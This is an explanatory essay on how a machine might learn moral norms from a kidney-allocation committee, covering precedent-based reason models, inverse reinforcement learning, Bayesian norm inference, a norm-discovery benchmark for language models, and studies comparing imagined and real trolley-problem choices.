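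| The facts omit an opposing factor that the members considered | No mention of Ruth's donation, which they discussed | Concludes too little |
| The facts include an opposing factor that the members didn't consider | Ruth's donation, which nobody had noticed | Concludes too much |

Concluding too little is usually safer than concluding too much, because a learner that wrongly treats a case as settled has no reason to ask the committee about it. If it instead treats a settled case as open, it can ask again, which wastes time but probably does no other harm unless the decision is urgent.

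### Contradictions and second thoughts

Sometimes a later decision reveals the mistake. Suppose the committee chooses a patient who has waited longer over a childless patient who would gain more, and gives the wait as its reason. That ranks waiting above gain, but the learner had recorded the reverse, so its priorities now contradict each other. If the learner had recorded the full reason for choosing Daniel, there would be no contradiction, because waiting can outrank gain alone while gain and dependants together outrank waiting.

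This safeguard works only while people make the decisions. If the machine makes them instead, it will choose the childless patient, and the committee will never make the decision that would have corrected it. Someone then has to review the machine's choices, as Dargasz's moral judge does.

Even when a contradiction appears, the learner can't be sure what caused it. The earlier reason may have been incomplete, the later case may have included something nobody recorded, or the members may have changed their minds. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) explains that Horty's models assume the earlier decisions are consistent with one another. Real courts sometimes contradict one another, and common-law systems handle this with the principle that the more recent decision of the higher court should prevail. A hospital committee has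 no higher court, and its latest decision is not necessarily its best.

The assumption of consistency is even harder to apply to individual people, who sometimes change their answers to the same difficult pair, as the kidney questionnaires showed. If someone chooses Daniel on Monday and Ruth on Tuesday with the same facts in mind, her answers contradict each other whatever reasons she gives. Choosing Daniel implies that her reason for him takes priority over everything in Ruth's favour, and choosing Ruth implies the reverse. A model that fits weights to her answers can treat one of them as a slip. The basic reason model treats every decision as binding, so it would need a way to discount mistakes before it could learn from people like these.

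When the reason given for a ruling seems incomplete, a later court can reinterpret the ruling more narrowly, which Mullins calls "restrictive reinterpretation". Suppose that after the ruling about the assistance dog, another passenger has an assistance dog that is neither leashed nor caged. The only reason given in the ruling was that the dog was an assistance animal, so this passenger should win too. But a court that dislikes this result can reread the ruling as depending on both facts, that the dog was an assistance animal and that it was restrained. The ruling then no longer decides the new case. Mullins gives a real example involving an old doctrine that employers were not liable when one employee injured another. The House of Lords avoided the doctrine by reading earlier rulings as applying only to employees engaged in the same activity.

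Mullins proves that rereading a ruling in this way never makes a consistent set of rulings inconsistent, because it can only remove priorities. But a court could do this to every ruling. If each reason were expanded to include every fact that favoured the winner, the reason model would become equivalent to the result model, and the reasons that courts had given would no longer constrain anyone. Horty regards such rereadings as a form of overruling. Mullins agrees but considers them milder than ordinary overruling, because the court must still respect the facts and outcome of the earlier case.

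Much of that dispute is about authority, since a later court that changes an earlier court's reason overrides what the earlier court decided. This concern about authority doesn't apply to a machine trying to learn a committee's norms. If the secretary's note was incomplete, correcting it brings the machine closer to what the members actually judged.

The collapse is still a practical danger. Whenever the committee dislikes what its stated reason implies, it could add another of Daniel's advantages, first his children, then his tissue match, then his attendance. Each addition might be part of the original reason or an excuse to avoid an unwelcome result, and it is unclear how well people can tell the difference in their own case. A learner that accepted every addition would end up with all four factors as the reason, which is no more than it could have learned from the vote alone.

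### Which facts did the person have in mind?

So far the facts of each case have been fairly easy to establish, apart from some gaps in the record. This is mostly true of questionnaires, because the researcher writes the descriptions. If the researcher tells a respondent that Daniel would gain more and has two children, and that Ruth has waited longer, the learner knows all the facts that the respondent received.

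The learner has no record of what a respondent assumes beyond the description unless she mentions it. In the kidney interviews, some people cared about waiting time because they took it as a sign of urgency. Suppose one of them chooses Ruth and gives her longer wait as the reason. The learner infers that waiting outranks gain and dependants, and applies this to a patient who has waited for years but does not urgently need a kidney. Urgency was part of the respondent's reason, but it appeared in neither the description nor her answer. The result model would not have prevented this mistake, because it includes every recorded supporting factor in the reason, but only those.

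Descriptions also leave things out. If one doesn't mention dependants, a respondent may assume the patient has none or may not think about it. Mullins discusses the same problem in legal cases. When a court has no information about whether a dog was on a leash, it can't assume the dog was loose. Even when a factor is known to be absent, its absence may not help the other side. For example, bribing a company's employee to get a trade secret counts against the defendant, but not having bribed anyone doesn't count in the defendant's favour. A questionnaire writer can reduce the uncertainty by stating that a patient has no dependants, but she can't do this for everything a respondent might wonder about.

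Observing real choices is harder, because nobody gives the observer a list of facts. Ruth's file might run to dozens of pages, with a note about her donation near the end. If the observer assumes the committee knew everything in the file, she will conclude that it ranks gain above a past donation, when perhaps nobody had read that far. But if she records only what the members say aloud, she may miss something they all took into account without discussing it.

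The committee may not have had a single reason either. Of the five members who voted for Daniel, two might have done so because of his gain and three because of his children. Saying that "the committee chose him for his gain" would then misrepresent three of the five. If the observer can ask each member, it would be more accurate to treat each vote as a separate decision with its own facts and reason.

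When she can't ask, she should avoid false conclusions by including in the reason every factor in the winner's favour that might have mattered, but only those in the loser's favour that she is confident the members considered. For Daniel and Ruth, she would record Daniel's gain, children, tissue match and attendance, but leave out Ruth's donation unless someone had mentioned it. After a year of such records, the learner would have few mistaken priorities, but it might have little evidence for judging a patient who did not closely resemble an earlier winner.

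## What can a learner infer from watching choices alone?

An observer who can't ask the committee anything can still study its decisions, and inverse reinforcement learning is the main method for learning from decisions alone. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer assigns a number, called a reward, to each action in each situation, and a program learns by trial and error how to maximise its total reward over time. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program instead receives a record of someone's behaviour and looks for rewards that would make that behaviour the best available, or close to it.

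The advantage of inferring a reward over copying people is that the reward can be applied to circumstances nobody has observed. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys this work and a branch of economics that arrived at nearly the same mathematics. In one example, economists inferred what Danish car owners wanted from how they bought and traded cars under a very high car tax, then used the result to predict the effects of lowering the tax. The largest published application Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where researchers used 110 million trips to infer how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on the inferred reward improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

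### The noisy-rational formula

People don't choose the best option every time, so most methods assume that they are noisily rational, which means that better options are more likely but never certain. The probability that someone in situation s chooses option a is:

P(a in s) = e^(Q(s,a) ÷ σ) ÷ [the sum of e^(Q(s,b) ÷ σ) over every available option b]

Q(s,a) is the total value of choosing a, including the immediate reward and the value of whatever is likely to follow. The noise level, σ, determines how reliably the person picks the best option. If three patients have values of 2, 1 and 0 and σ is 1, the committee chooses the first about 67% of the time, the second 24% and the third 9%.

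With two options and σ set to 1, this is the formula that researchers fit to kidney questionnaires, with Q replacing a patient's score. The new part is "whatever is likely to follow". A questionnaire item ends when the respondent answers it, but a real decision affects later ones, so an observer has to work out how much the person's expectations about the future affected the choice.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

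Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called the central difficulty "degeneracy", meaning that many different rewards would make the observed behaviour optimal. As *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) notes, these even include a reward of zero for everything. Under that reward, all the decisions the committee could have made are equally good, so the ones it did make count as optimal.

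Noisy rationality rules out that extreme case, because a committee with no preferences would choose at random, but it leaves many others. Suppose there are ten situations with three options in each, so the learner must work out 30 rewards. Even if it has watched long enough to know the probability of every choice exactly, it has only 20 independent numbers, two per situation, because the three probabilities in each situation must add up to 1. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that the learner can assign any value to being in each situation and still find a reward that fits the behaviour.

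This matters for norms because the missing information is whether people value an option for its immediate or its future rewards. Suppose a hospital can transplant a mediocre kidney today or decline it and hope for a better one next month. The committee declines 73% of the time, so with σ at 1, declining must be worth 1 more than accepting. Perhaps the members have no objection to mediocre kidneys, but a better one, worth 2 more, turns up half the time and waiting does no harm. Or perhaps they think it wrong to transplant a mediocre kidney, and declining is worth 1 in itself. Both explanations predict the same decisions, so a learner who sees only those decisions can't tell whether the committee is following a norm or calculating that it should wait.

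Watching members choose in a different environment can distinguish calculating from following the norm. In a hospital where a better kidney turns up only one time in ten, members who were calculating would decline 55% of the time, while those following the norm would still decline 73% of the time. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that if people are noisily rational in the way the formula describes, a learner that observes choices made under the same reward in two sufficiently different environments can recover that reward up to an added constant, which doesn't affect choices. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the exact condition for doing this with two people who share a reward but act in different environments.

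A learner that does not make this separation can fail badly when circumstances change. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment with a simulated four-legged robot. A program that had imitated good walking failed completely when the researchers disabled two of the legs. Another program, designed to separate the reward from the environment, found a way to crawl.

### What people want and how well they pursue it

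The two-hospital solution works only if the learner already knows how people turn what they want into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this step the planner, which includes a person's skill, biases and forgetfulness. The learner sees only the behaviour that the planner and the reward (what the person wants) produce together, and has to infer both from it.

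Without assumptions about the planner, this is impossible. For any behaviour and any reward, there is a planner that connects them, if only one that ignores the reward and produces the observed behaviour anyway. Suppose the committee nearly always chooses the patient who would gain the most years. All of these explanations fit:

- The members want to maximise years gained, and they are good at it.
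- They want to minimise years gained, and they are so bad at it that they do the opposite every time.
- They want nothing in particular and act from habit.
- They want to make exactly the decisions they made, whatever those were.

A learner can't tell what the committee wants from its exact opposite by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the planner and the reward. A program that reproduces the committee's behaviour needs only a few more lines to become the explanation that the members acted from habit, or that they wanted whatever they did, so these are close to the simplest explanations possible. And if the programmer puts a minus sign in front of both the reward and the planner, the program is barely longer and produces the same behaviour, but the members now want the opposite.

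These results assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is considerably longer than the silly ones. They argue that a sensible account of a person has to include the size of each of her biases and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The problem of the minus signs doesn't depend on this conjecture.

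Nobody would seriously believe that the committee fails at its aims every time. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people constantly judge one another's aims and mistakes, and often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational. They call these "normative assumptions", and observation alone can't supply them. This seems right, and it makes the practical problem smaller than the theorem suggests. A programmer can rule out the absurd explanations with a few mild assumptions, but cases with several believable explanations remain difficult.

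### One surprising kidney

Suppose that for eleven months the committee has chosen the patient who would gain more years. In December it chooses Harold, who is 67 and would gain eight years, over Nadia, who is 35 and would gain 25.

| Explanation | What happened | What a machine should do in a similar case |
|---|---|---|
| A value | The members thought Harold's nine-year wait mattered more than Nadia's larger gain | Choose the patient with the very long wait |
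| A mistake | Someone misread Nadia's file | Choose the patient who would gain more |
| A rule | The hospital reserves kidneys from donors over 65 for patients over 65 | Check the donor's age |
| An unseen fact | Nadia had developed an infection that morning | Choose the patient who would gain more, unless she is ill |

A noisy-rational model fitted to the year's decisions would probably treat this one as a random mistake. That may be the best guess about a single decision, but if the members were acting on a value that rarely comes up, it discards the evidence of that value.

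More observation would help test some of these explanations. A rule about older donors should show up again whenever the hospital receives an older kidney, while misread files should be rare. But a bias will also recur. If the members always overrate the patient whom the surgeon presents first, the model will mistake that for a value.

Unseen facts cause a similar problem, because people act on what they believe about them. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) finds that an agent's behaviour only partly reveals its picture of the world. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob has been betting confidently. Instead of folding, she calls his bet, which ends the hand. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that Bob probably can't beat her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from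 his confidence that he has the better hand. These opposite goals lead to the same move because her beliefs differ too.

### Norms as shared constraints

Besides inferring a reward from one pattern of behaviour, a learner can look for evidence of norms by comparing people who want different things, because norms apply to everyone in a setting. A committee member who never discusses a patient's religion may just find the subject dull, but if seven members who disagree about almost everything else all avoid it, a norm is a better explanation than all seven finding it dull.

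*Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019) turns this idea into a model. An actor can comply with a possible norm or break it, and a bystander who sees it broken can object or say nothing. Each has their own desire, but the norm, if it exists, influences both. The learner starts with some degree of belief in the norm and updates it after observing each action.

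For example, suppose you are in a foreign cafeteria and think there is a 50% chance of a norm of returning trays. You guess that 80% of people would return their trays if there were a norm and 30% if there weren't. Someone leaves a tray on the table. The chance of that is 20% with a norm and 70% without one, so your belief in the norm falls from 50% to 22%. Then a stranger tells the person off. If you think a rebuke would follow 40% of the time with a norm and 5% without one, your belief rises to about 70%, higher than it was before the violation.

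Tan and Ong tested whether people reason this way with 200 Americans recruited online. The participants read illustrated stories about someone leaving a tray in a restaurant and someone dropping paper in the street. For each story, some participants estimated how likely people were to act in various ways if the norm existed and if it didn't. The researchers put these estimates into their models and compared the results with what other participants concluded. As in the example, people's belief in a norm fell after a violation and rose after a bystander objected.

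The experiment gave less clear evidence about how people think norms work. In the best model for the litter story, a norm affects what people want and also influences their actions directly. This model's predictions correlated at 0.93 with participants' judgements, compared with 0.89 and 0.83 for two simpler models. In the tray story, the simpler models did slightly better. Before reading about anyone's behaviour, many participants were already sure that the norms existed, which left little room for learning. The study also tested how people interpret a violation pointed out to them in a short story, which is easier than noticing one in a crowded restaurant.

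### Sanctions and apologies

Sanctions help a learner separate norms from mere regularities. The committee may always discuss patients in alphabetical order, but if nobody minds when the chair starts with the letter M, the order is only a convention. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) defines choosing one option over another as normative if a conventional pattern of sanctions (approval or disapproval) supports it. A later version, *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026), adds that sanctions also teach bystanders what is acceptable, and that by the age of two or three, children react badly to people who break norms.

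Unlike a sanction, an apology can help the learner tell whether a choice was a mistake or reflects the person's values. If a member votes for a friend's cousin and later apologises, she probably sees her vote as a lapse from a norm she accepts. If she defends the vote, she may reject the norm or think it has an exception. However, some people apologise only to end an argument.

However, sanctions show what a group enforces, which may differ from what its members think is right. A junior doctor might get a cold look for questioning a senior surgeon in front of a committee, even if most of its members believe she ought to speak up. *Reading the Room* (2026) also points out that sanctions often carry no explicit information about which rule someone broke. The doctor knows the surgeon disapproved of something she did, but it could have been her question, her tone or her timing.

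Recent language models have difficulty with this kind of learning even when the sanctions are obvious. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model control a newcomer in a simulated café, shop or similar place. The other characters followed a hidden and deliberately arbitrary norm, such as queuing in a zigzag, and a red X appeared on anyone who broke it. The newcomer had 200 moves to work out the norm, then had to complete new tasks without breaking it.

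Claude Opus 5, the best of the models tested, succeeded in 55.3% of the tests, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0%. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its score rose to 90.7%, so most of the difficulty lay in discovering the norm. The human score of 88.0% is based on the best performance on each of 25 norms, so it is a poor guide to how the average person would do.

The models' beliefs about the norm improved most after they broke it themselves, less after they saw others break it, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. GPT-5.6 Sol believed that nobody could move within six squares of a member of another group. It watched other characters make 173 such moves without penalty and kept the belief until its own move drew a penalty. Training a small model on similar problems raised its score on unfamiliar norms from 0% to 13.7% at best, but barely improved its learning from other characters'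 behaviour. Newer or larger models may do better. But a machine that learns mainly by breaking norms is poorly suited to learning from a kidney committee, because its violations could harm patients.

### Rare cases, missing options and the effect of being watched

Some limits would remain even if the learner drew every inference correctly. Rare cases may take a long time to appear. Cao and colleagues show that an observer can learn how likely each choice is in each situation, but only by assuming that every situation keeps recurring forever. A kidney committee might go ten years without having to decide whether a prisoner and the person he injured should have equal claims to the same organ. Rawat and Rust report that some popular methods cannot determine the value of an action that the observed people never took.

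People also choose only among the options they have, so according to the formula, their choices reveal differences in value between those options and nothing about any others. If the hospital removes heavy drinkers from the list before the committee meets, the votes give no evidence of how the members would treat heavy drinkers. An observer who doesn't know about the screening may notice that heavy drinkers never get kidneys and conclude that the members always reject them. The committee may also dislike having to choose between Ruth and Daniel and prefer that the hospital spend money on recruiting more donors, but the members can't express this by voting on who gets a kidney.

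The observer may change what she observes. Researchers often call this the Hawthorne effect, after studies at a factory near Chicago in the 1920s and 1930s. With a stranger taking notes, committee members might read the files more carefully, or avoid voting for a patient they happen to like. Their votes would then be worse evidence of how the committee normally behaves. If being watched makes people act in ways they could defend, the votes could still reveal more about the committee's norms, but members might instead act on the norms they think the observer holds. She can check for an effect by comparing the votes with minutes from before she arrived. If parents did much better in the earlier meetings, her presence may have changed the votes, although the patients may also have been different.

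### Weaker assumptions, or a question

The learner can allow for some people being more rational than others. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) let the researcher set a limit on how far each person's behaviour falls short of the best possible. The program keeps only the rewards under which everyone stays within their limit, so adding a person can rule out rewards but never add any. The method can work even if nobody comes close to behaving perfectly, as long as people's behaviour is varied enough. On a kidney committee, a surgeon who judges medical risk well and a social worker who judges family support well might together rule out more rewards than either could alone.

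Watching people doesn't reveal how far their choices fall short of the best ones, so the program's limits on that shortfall have to come from somewhere else. The program may discard the correct reward if the limits are too strict, and it will keep a great many rewards if they are loose. A reward that gives the same number to every action always fits, so the program needs another way to choose among the rewards that remain. The method also assumes that everyone is pursuing the same reward, which is doubtful for a committee that votes five to two.

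Observing more environments has a similar limitation. It can separate immediate from future rewards if the learner knows how people plan. But if the members overrate whoever comes first, they may do so in every hospital. Armstrong and Mindermann stress that observing people in more settings need not resolve this kind of uncertainty.

Asking is often quicker. Asking the members "Why Harold?" could distinguish all four explanations of the December kidney in a minute, and asking Alice what she thought Bob was holding would do the same for the poker hand. A learner could then use the answers together with the votes. But Armstrong and Mindermann don't think people's own accounts are conclusive, because what people say about their values can change with the order of the questions, and people don't notice some of their own biases. If the members say they misread Nadia's file, the learner still has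 to assume that they know why they voted as they did.

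## Do answers to imagined dilemmas predict what people do?

A questionnaire asks a committee member about decisions she has never faced, whereas when she explains a vote, she is talking about a decision she has made. If a hospital wants a machine to allocate kidneys as she would, her questionnaire answers help only as far as they match what she does when allocating real ones.

Answers to imagined dilemmas can fail to match real choices in two ways. The average answer may differ from the average choice, or a person's answers may fail to predict that same person's choices. Either can happen without the other. Suppose 60 out of 100 people say they would give a kidney to the younger of two patients, and 60 later do. The averages match. But if those 60 are 36 of the people who said they would and 24 of the 40 who said they wouldn't, then 60% of each group chose the younger patient, and knowing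 a person's answer didn't help predict their choice. Now suppose everyone gives a charity exactly half of what they said they would. The average answer is twice the average donation, but anyone who knows about the halving can predict each donation exactly.

A learner can correct for a uniform difference between what people say they would do and what they do, once someone has measured it. But if a person's answers don't predict their actions, no correction will let a machine use those answers to predict what that person will do, although it might still predict what proportion of a group will make each choice.

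### Shocks for money

*What We Say and What We Do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012) compared imagined and real choices between making money and sparing someone else mild electric shocks. People said they would give up more money to spare the other person than they gave up when the shocks were real, according to the summary in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* (Colman, Gold and Pulford, 2019). FeldmanHall and colleagues also found that adding contextual detail to the imagined version brought the answers closer to the real choices.

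This is a shift in the average, so the people who promised most weren't necessarily the ones who kept most for themselves. Colman and colleagues suggest that the shift may reflect the hot-cold empathy gap. A calm person underestimates how much a strong feeling will change what she wants, and can overestimate how bad an unpleasant feeling will be.

Money complicates the result because people may have judged the real case as they judged the imagined one, then acted against that judgement out of self-interest. Later experiments mostly removed this temptation by using the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot proposed in 1967. In its usual form, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and someone can divert it onto another track where it will kill one. Consequentialists, who judge an act by its results, generally favour diverting it. Deontologists hold that some acts are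 wrong whatever their results, and psychologists usually count refusing to divert the trolley as the deontological choice.

### One mouse or five

In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) staged this dilemma with mice. One at a time, 192 students entered a laboratory where a shock machine was wired to two cages, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. An experimenter explained that the five would get a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button, which would send the shock to the single mouse instead. The machine never delivered a shock, and the students learned this immediately afterwards. Another 83 students only read a description of the situation and were asked, "Would you press the button?"

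Among those who read the description, 34% declined to redirect the shock, compared with 16% of those in the laboratory. So people were more willing to hurt one mouse to spare five when they believed, or half believed, that the mice were really in danger.

Students who faced the real choice said afterwards that they had been, on average, 55% sure no shock would come. Only 12 had been certain, most reported feeling very uncomfortable, and leaving out the sceptics didn't change the results. Still, many were deciding about a shock they thought might never happen. The two groups may also have differed in other ways, since the 83 students given the imagined version were those left in the pool after the researchers had filled the places in the real one.

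To test whether individual answers predicted who would press the button, Bostyn and colleagues had all the students rate, from 1 to 5, how appropriate it would be to sacrifice one person for several in ten imagined trolley-type dilemmas. The 192 did this one to two weeks before they came to the laboratory. The researchers then calculated an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of pressing the button rose with each unit of a student's score. A ratio of 1 would mean that the score predicted nothing. The ratio was 2.14 (p = .030) for the imagined mice and 1.35 (p = .406) for the real mice, which was too close to 1 to rule out chance.

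Students whose scores showed more approval of sacrifice did press the button sooner, and they had fewer doubts and felt less uncomfortable. Students who scored higher on a measure of psychopathy were more willing to sacrifice someone in the imagined dilemmas, as earlier research had found, but were no more or less likely to press the real button.

Nobody answered the question about imagined mice and then faced the real ones, so the experiment couldn't show whether a person's answer about a situation predicts what she will do in it. The 192 people who faced the real mice had given their views on ten other situations, with human victims. Those views are a less direct guide to their behavior than answers about the same cages and button would have been.

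### The dispute over prediction

In 2019 several groups of psychologists published criticisms of the study by Bostyn and colleagues, and *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* (Bostyn and Roets, 2019) replied to them. The study had found a significant association for the imagined choice and a non-significant one for the real choice, but had not tested whether the two associations differed. Two of the critics, Evans and Brandt, ran that test and found no significant difference.

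Calculated from the published test statistics, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 1.1 to 4.3 for the imagined choice and from about 0.7 to 2.7 for the real one. These intervals overlap so much that the scores may have predicted both choices equally well.

Bostyn and Roets accept the criticism but say the experiment was too small for this test, with less than a 50% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. They add that the group facing the real mice was large enough for at least a 97% chance of detecting an association as strong as the one for the imagined mice. That seems too confident, because the interval for the real choice includes 2.14. Only about 31 of the 192 students declined to press the button, which leaves little information about how they differed from the rest.

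The two sides also drew different conclusions from Bayes factors, which measure how strongly data favour one hypothesis over another. Evans and Brandt's factor favoured "no difference" by about 3.5 to 1. Bostyn and Roets calculated a second one and concluded that a stronger link with imagined choices was about 1.5 times as credible as no difference. Bostyn and Roets consider neither figure strong enough to settle the matter, and they are surely right.

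The students had also rated how appropriate it would be not to intervene, so Plunkett and Greene tried another measure, the difference between the two ratings. It had a marginally significant link with the real choice. Bostyn and Roets object that taking the difference discards information, since a student who strongly approves of both options gets the same score as one who approves of neither. They also point out that any link was small on either measure. The mouse experiment gives fairly good evidence that the average shifted, but it doesn't settle whether a person's answers predict what that person will do.

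### Orphans' meals and a shift the other way

Colman and colleagues objected instead that they had already staged trolley problems with real stakes and had found the opposite shift. Participants could click a switch so that one child in a Ugandan orphanage, rather than five, lost a meal that the researchers had set aside for the children. *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment*, a later article on such dilemmas, adds that participants saw photos and short biographies of some of the children.

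| | Said they would act | Acted when the choice was real |
|---|---|---|
| Orphans' meals, British participants | 91% | 80% |
| Orphans' meals, Chinese participants | 73% | 49% |
| Shocks to mice, Belgian students | 66% | 84% |

Bostyn and Roets think the two situations are too different for the results to conflict. The children would have had no extra meals without the experiment, so they gained overall whatever the participants chose. The loss also happened weeks later on another continent, while the mice were in the room. People may well respond differently to inflicting pain and to withholding a benefit, but nobody has run a comparison that varied only that feature.

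The opposite shifts also count against simple explanations of the gap. After the mouse experiment, Bostyn told Medical Xpress (2018), in *People make different moral choices in imagined versus real-life situations*, that students who had pressed the button often seemed apologetic. He suggested that people can give the most socially acceptable answer to an imaginary choice because they won't have to live with the consequences. That would fit if leaving the mice alone sounds more acceptable than pressing the button. But the orphanage participants intervened less often than they said they would, so in their case intervening would have to sound more acceptable. Unless we can tell independently which answer sounds acceptable, this explanation could account for a shift in either direction.

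### Saying what is right and saying what you would do

Colman and colleagues also point out that neither group in the mouse experiment said what was right. The students in the laboratory acted, and the others predicted what they themselves would do. A low match between the two would show that people are bad at predicting their own behaviour, but they could still have a settled view about what they ought to do.

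In a 2015 experiment with the orphans' meals, Gold, Pulford and Colman studied both actions and moral judgements in the same real situation. Some participants could save five meals by clicking a switch, and others by dragging a photo of the single child into the path of the threat. Significantly more people judged the action permissible when it took only a click, but there was no significant difference in how often people did it. Judgements of whether the action was right were related to behaviour but didn't determine it.

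Part of this gap between judgement and choice may be harmless. "Permissible" means only that an action isn't wrong, so someone who thinks both clicking and not clicking are permissible can do either without contradicting herself. Answers about what people may do can therefore be consistent with more choices than answers about what they must do.

Judgements can also change when the case becomes real. Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014), in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, moved the trolley problem to a game show, in which pressing a button would save five contestants' winnings but make another contestant lose theirs. When 1,215 people judged imagined cases, those who read about winnings of £200,000 were more likely to say that a member of the audience should press the button than that a contestant should. The usual trolley story produces the reverse pattern, with people more likely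 to say that a passenger on the train should act than that a bystander should. When Gold and colleagues staged the game in a laboratory with real losses, judgements about what the person ought to do returned to the trolley pattern, and judgements about whether the action was morally right no longer depended on the person's role.

Making the story more believable doesn't seem to be enough to prevent this. On average, participants rated the believability of the imagined game shows at 4.2 and 4.5 out of 7, compared with 3.2 for the runaway train. But these ratings had almost no correlation with participants' moral judgements (0.06). A questionnaire writer who replaces trolleys with realistic hospital cases may get better answers for other reasons, such as familiar details, but can't assume that those answers will match judgements about real patients.

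### Two people or one

Bostyn's group later repeated the experiment with human volunteers and real shocks. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 794 participants in total. Bostyn describes the procedure in an essay for the magazine Psyche, *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*. Participants first answered traditional imagined dilemmas, such as whether a general should bomb a terrorist hideout if the bombs would also hit a kindergarten. Two weeks later, each entered a room where three people sat with electrodes on their wrists. Two of the three would get a painful but safe shock unless the participant walked up to the third, looked them in the eye and pressed a button on their shoulder.

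This time the answers to imagined dilemmas did predict the real choices. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* calls the prediction moderate, while Bostyn's essay describes the connection as "only very modest". This experiment is better evidence than the mouse experiment because its sample was four times as large and its participants watched the shocks happen. As with the mice, the imagined dilemmas were about other situations, so a question about the shocks themselves, asked beforehand, might have predicted the choices better.

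The researchers expected two other features to matter. In the first experiment, they varied whether participants had to act up close or could act from a distance. In the second, they varied the sex of the people who might get the shock. Neither made a significant difference to what participants chose.

Earlier shocks did influence people's choices. After watching the first shocks, participants faced the same choice again with the same three people, and about a third switched. An earlier version of the paper, *Beyond Hypotheticals* (2024), covers 438 participants and gives the figure as 35%. Most of those who switched did so to spread the pain more evenly. Bostyn writes that knowing a participant's first decision did not help predict the second. This can be true even though about two-thirds stuck to their choice, if one option was much more popular than the other. For example, if 79% of people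 redirected the shock in each round, and their second choices were unrelated to their first, about a third would switch.

When people answered a repeated pair differently in the kidney questionnaires, the researchers had good reason to treat many of the changes as wavering. Here a change could express a steady norm that nobody should suffer twice while someone else escapes. A learner that recorded each round separately would record the same person making opposite choices in seemingly identical cases. Its record of the second round would need to include what happened in the first, just as a learner observing the kidney committee might need a record of who got the last ten kidneys.

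### What the participants gave as their reasons

Some participants gave reasons that matched the two theories, saying that it is better for one person to suffer than two or that they refused to harm anyone. Many gave other reasons. One thought the person sitting alone was already unlucky, while the other two had each other's company. Another didn't want to be responsible for choosing a victim and preferred to leave it to fate, which had decided who sat where.

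The remark about the person sitting alone shows that a real scene can introduce a factor the designers never meant to test. They needed two people on one side and one on the other, and probably thought of this as a difference in numbers, but the participant noticed that the two had company and the third person didn't. Someone who read that "two people will receive a shock unless you redirect it to a third" might never have thought about who was alone.

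As in the kidney interviews, people could make the same choice for different reasons. Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, criticise psychologists for labelling action "utilitarian" (a form of consequentialism) and inaction "deontological", and give the mouse experiment as an example. The labels are justified only if people reason in no other way, if utilitarian reasoning always leads to action and deontological reasoning to inaction, and if nobody makes mistakes. If half the participants act and half don't, half may be utilitarians and half deontologists, but everyone may also have chosen at random, or have reasoned as a utilitarian and made mistakes half the time.

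For this reason, the shift with the mice shows that more people pressed the button, but not that facing a real choice made them more consequentialist. Bostyn and colleagues wrote that the students who pressed it acted out of "a genuine concern for the greater good". They drew this conclusion from the choices and the personality scores, although they had asked every student for a motive during the debriefing.

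### Four years later, with other people's dollars

In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) tested whether imagined choices predict real ones over a much longer time. The 301 participants had answered six imagined trolley problems about human lives four to five years earlier. Now they saw pictures of a trolley heading for bags of money, each of which was another participant's $1 bonus. The trolley would destroy the bags on the main track unless they pulled a lever to send it down a side track. The 15 scenarios had up to five bags on each track. Dickinson randomly selected groups of participants and one scenario for real payment, and the person whose choice counted always kept her own bonus.

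Dickinson classified people by their whole pattern of choices and estimated how much more likely someone was to show a pattern with real money if they had shown it with imagined lives. The figures below adjust for age, sex, sleepiness, generosity and score on a test of cognitive reflection, which uses puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. The p-values are one-tailed, as Dickinson planned before collecting the data, and would be twice as large under the more common two-tailed test.

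| Pattern of choices | Increase in probability | p |
|---|---|---|
| Always chose the smaller loss | 13 percentage points | .003 |
| Always chose the smaller loss when both tracks had victims or bags | 7 points | .058 |
| At least once failed to prevent a larger loss | 18 points | .035 |
| At least once pulled the lever when this caused an equal or larger loss | 13 points | .072 |

The clearest result, in the first row, includes scenarios in which one track was empty. If five bags are on the main track and none on the side track, pulling the lever saves five bonuses and costs nobody anything. Consequentialists and deontologists agree about that case, so a person who doesn't pull the lever is probably careless or spiteful. The second row covers only true dilemmas, where saving some people's money costs somebody else's. The prediction was weaker for these, perhaps partly because the earlier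 questionnaire contained few of them. The 18 points in the third row are based on only about 14 people who ever failed to prevent a larger loss.

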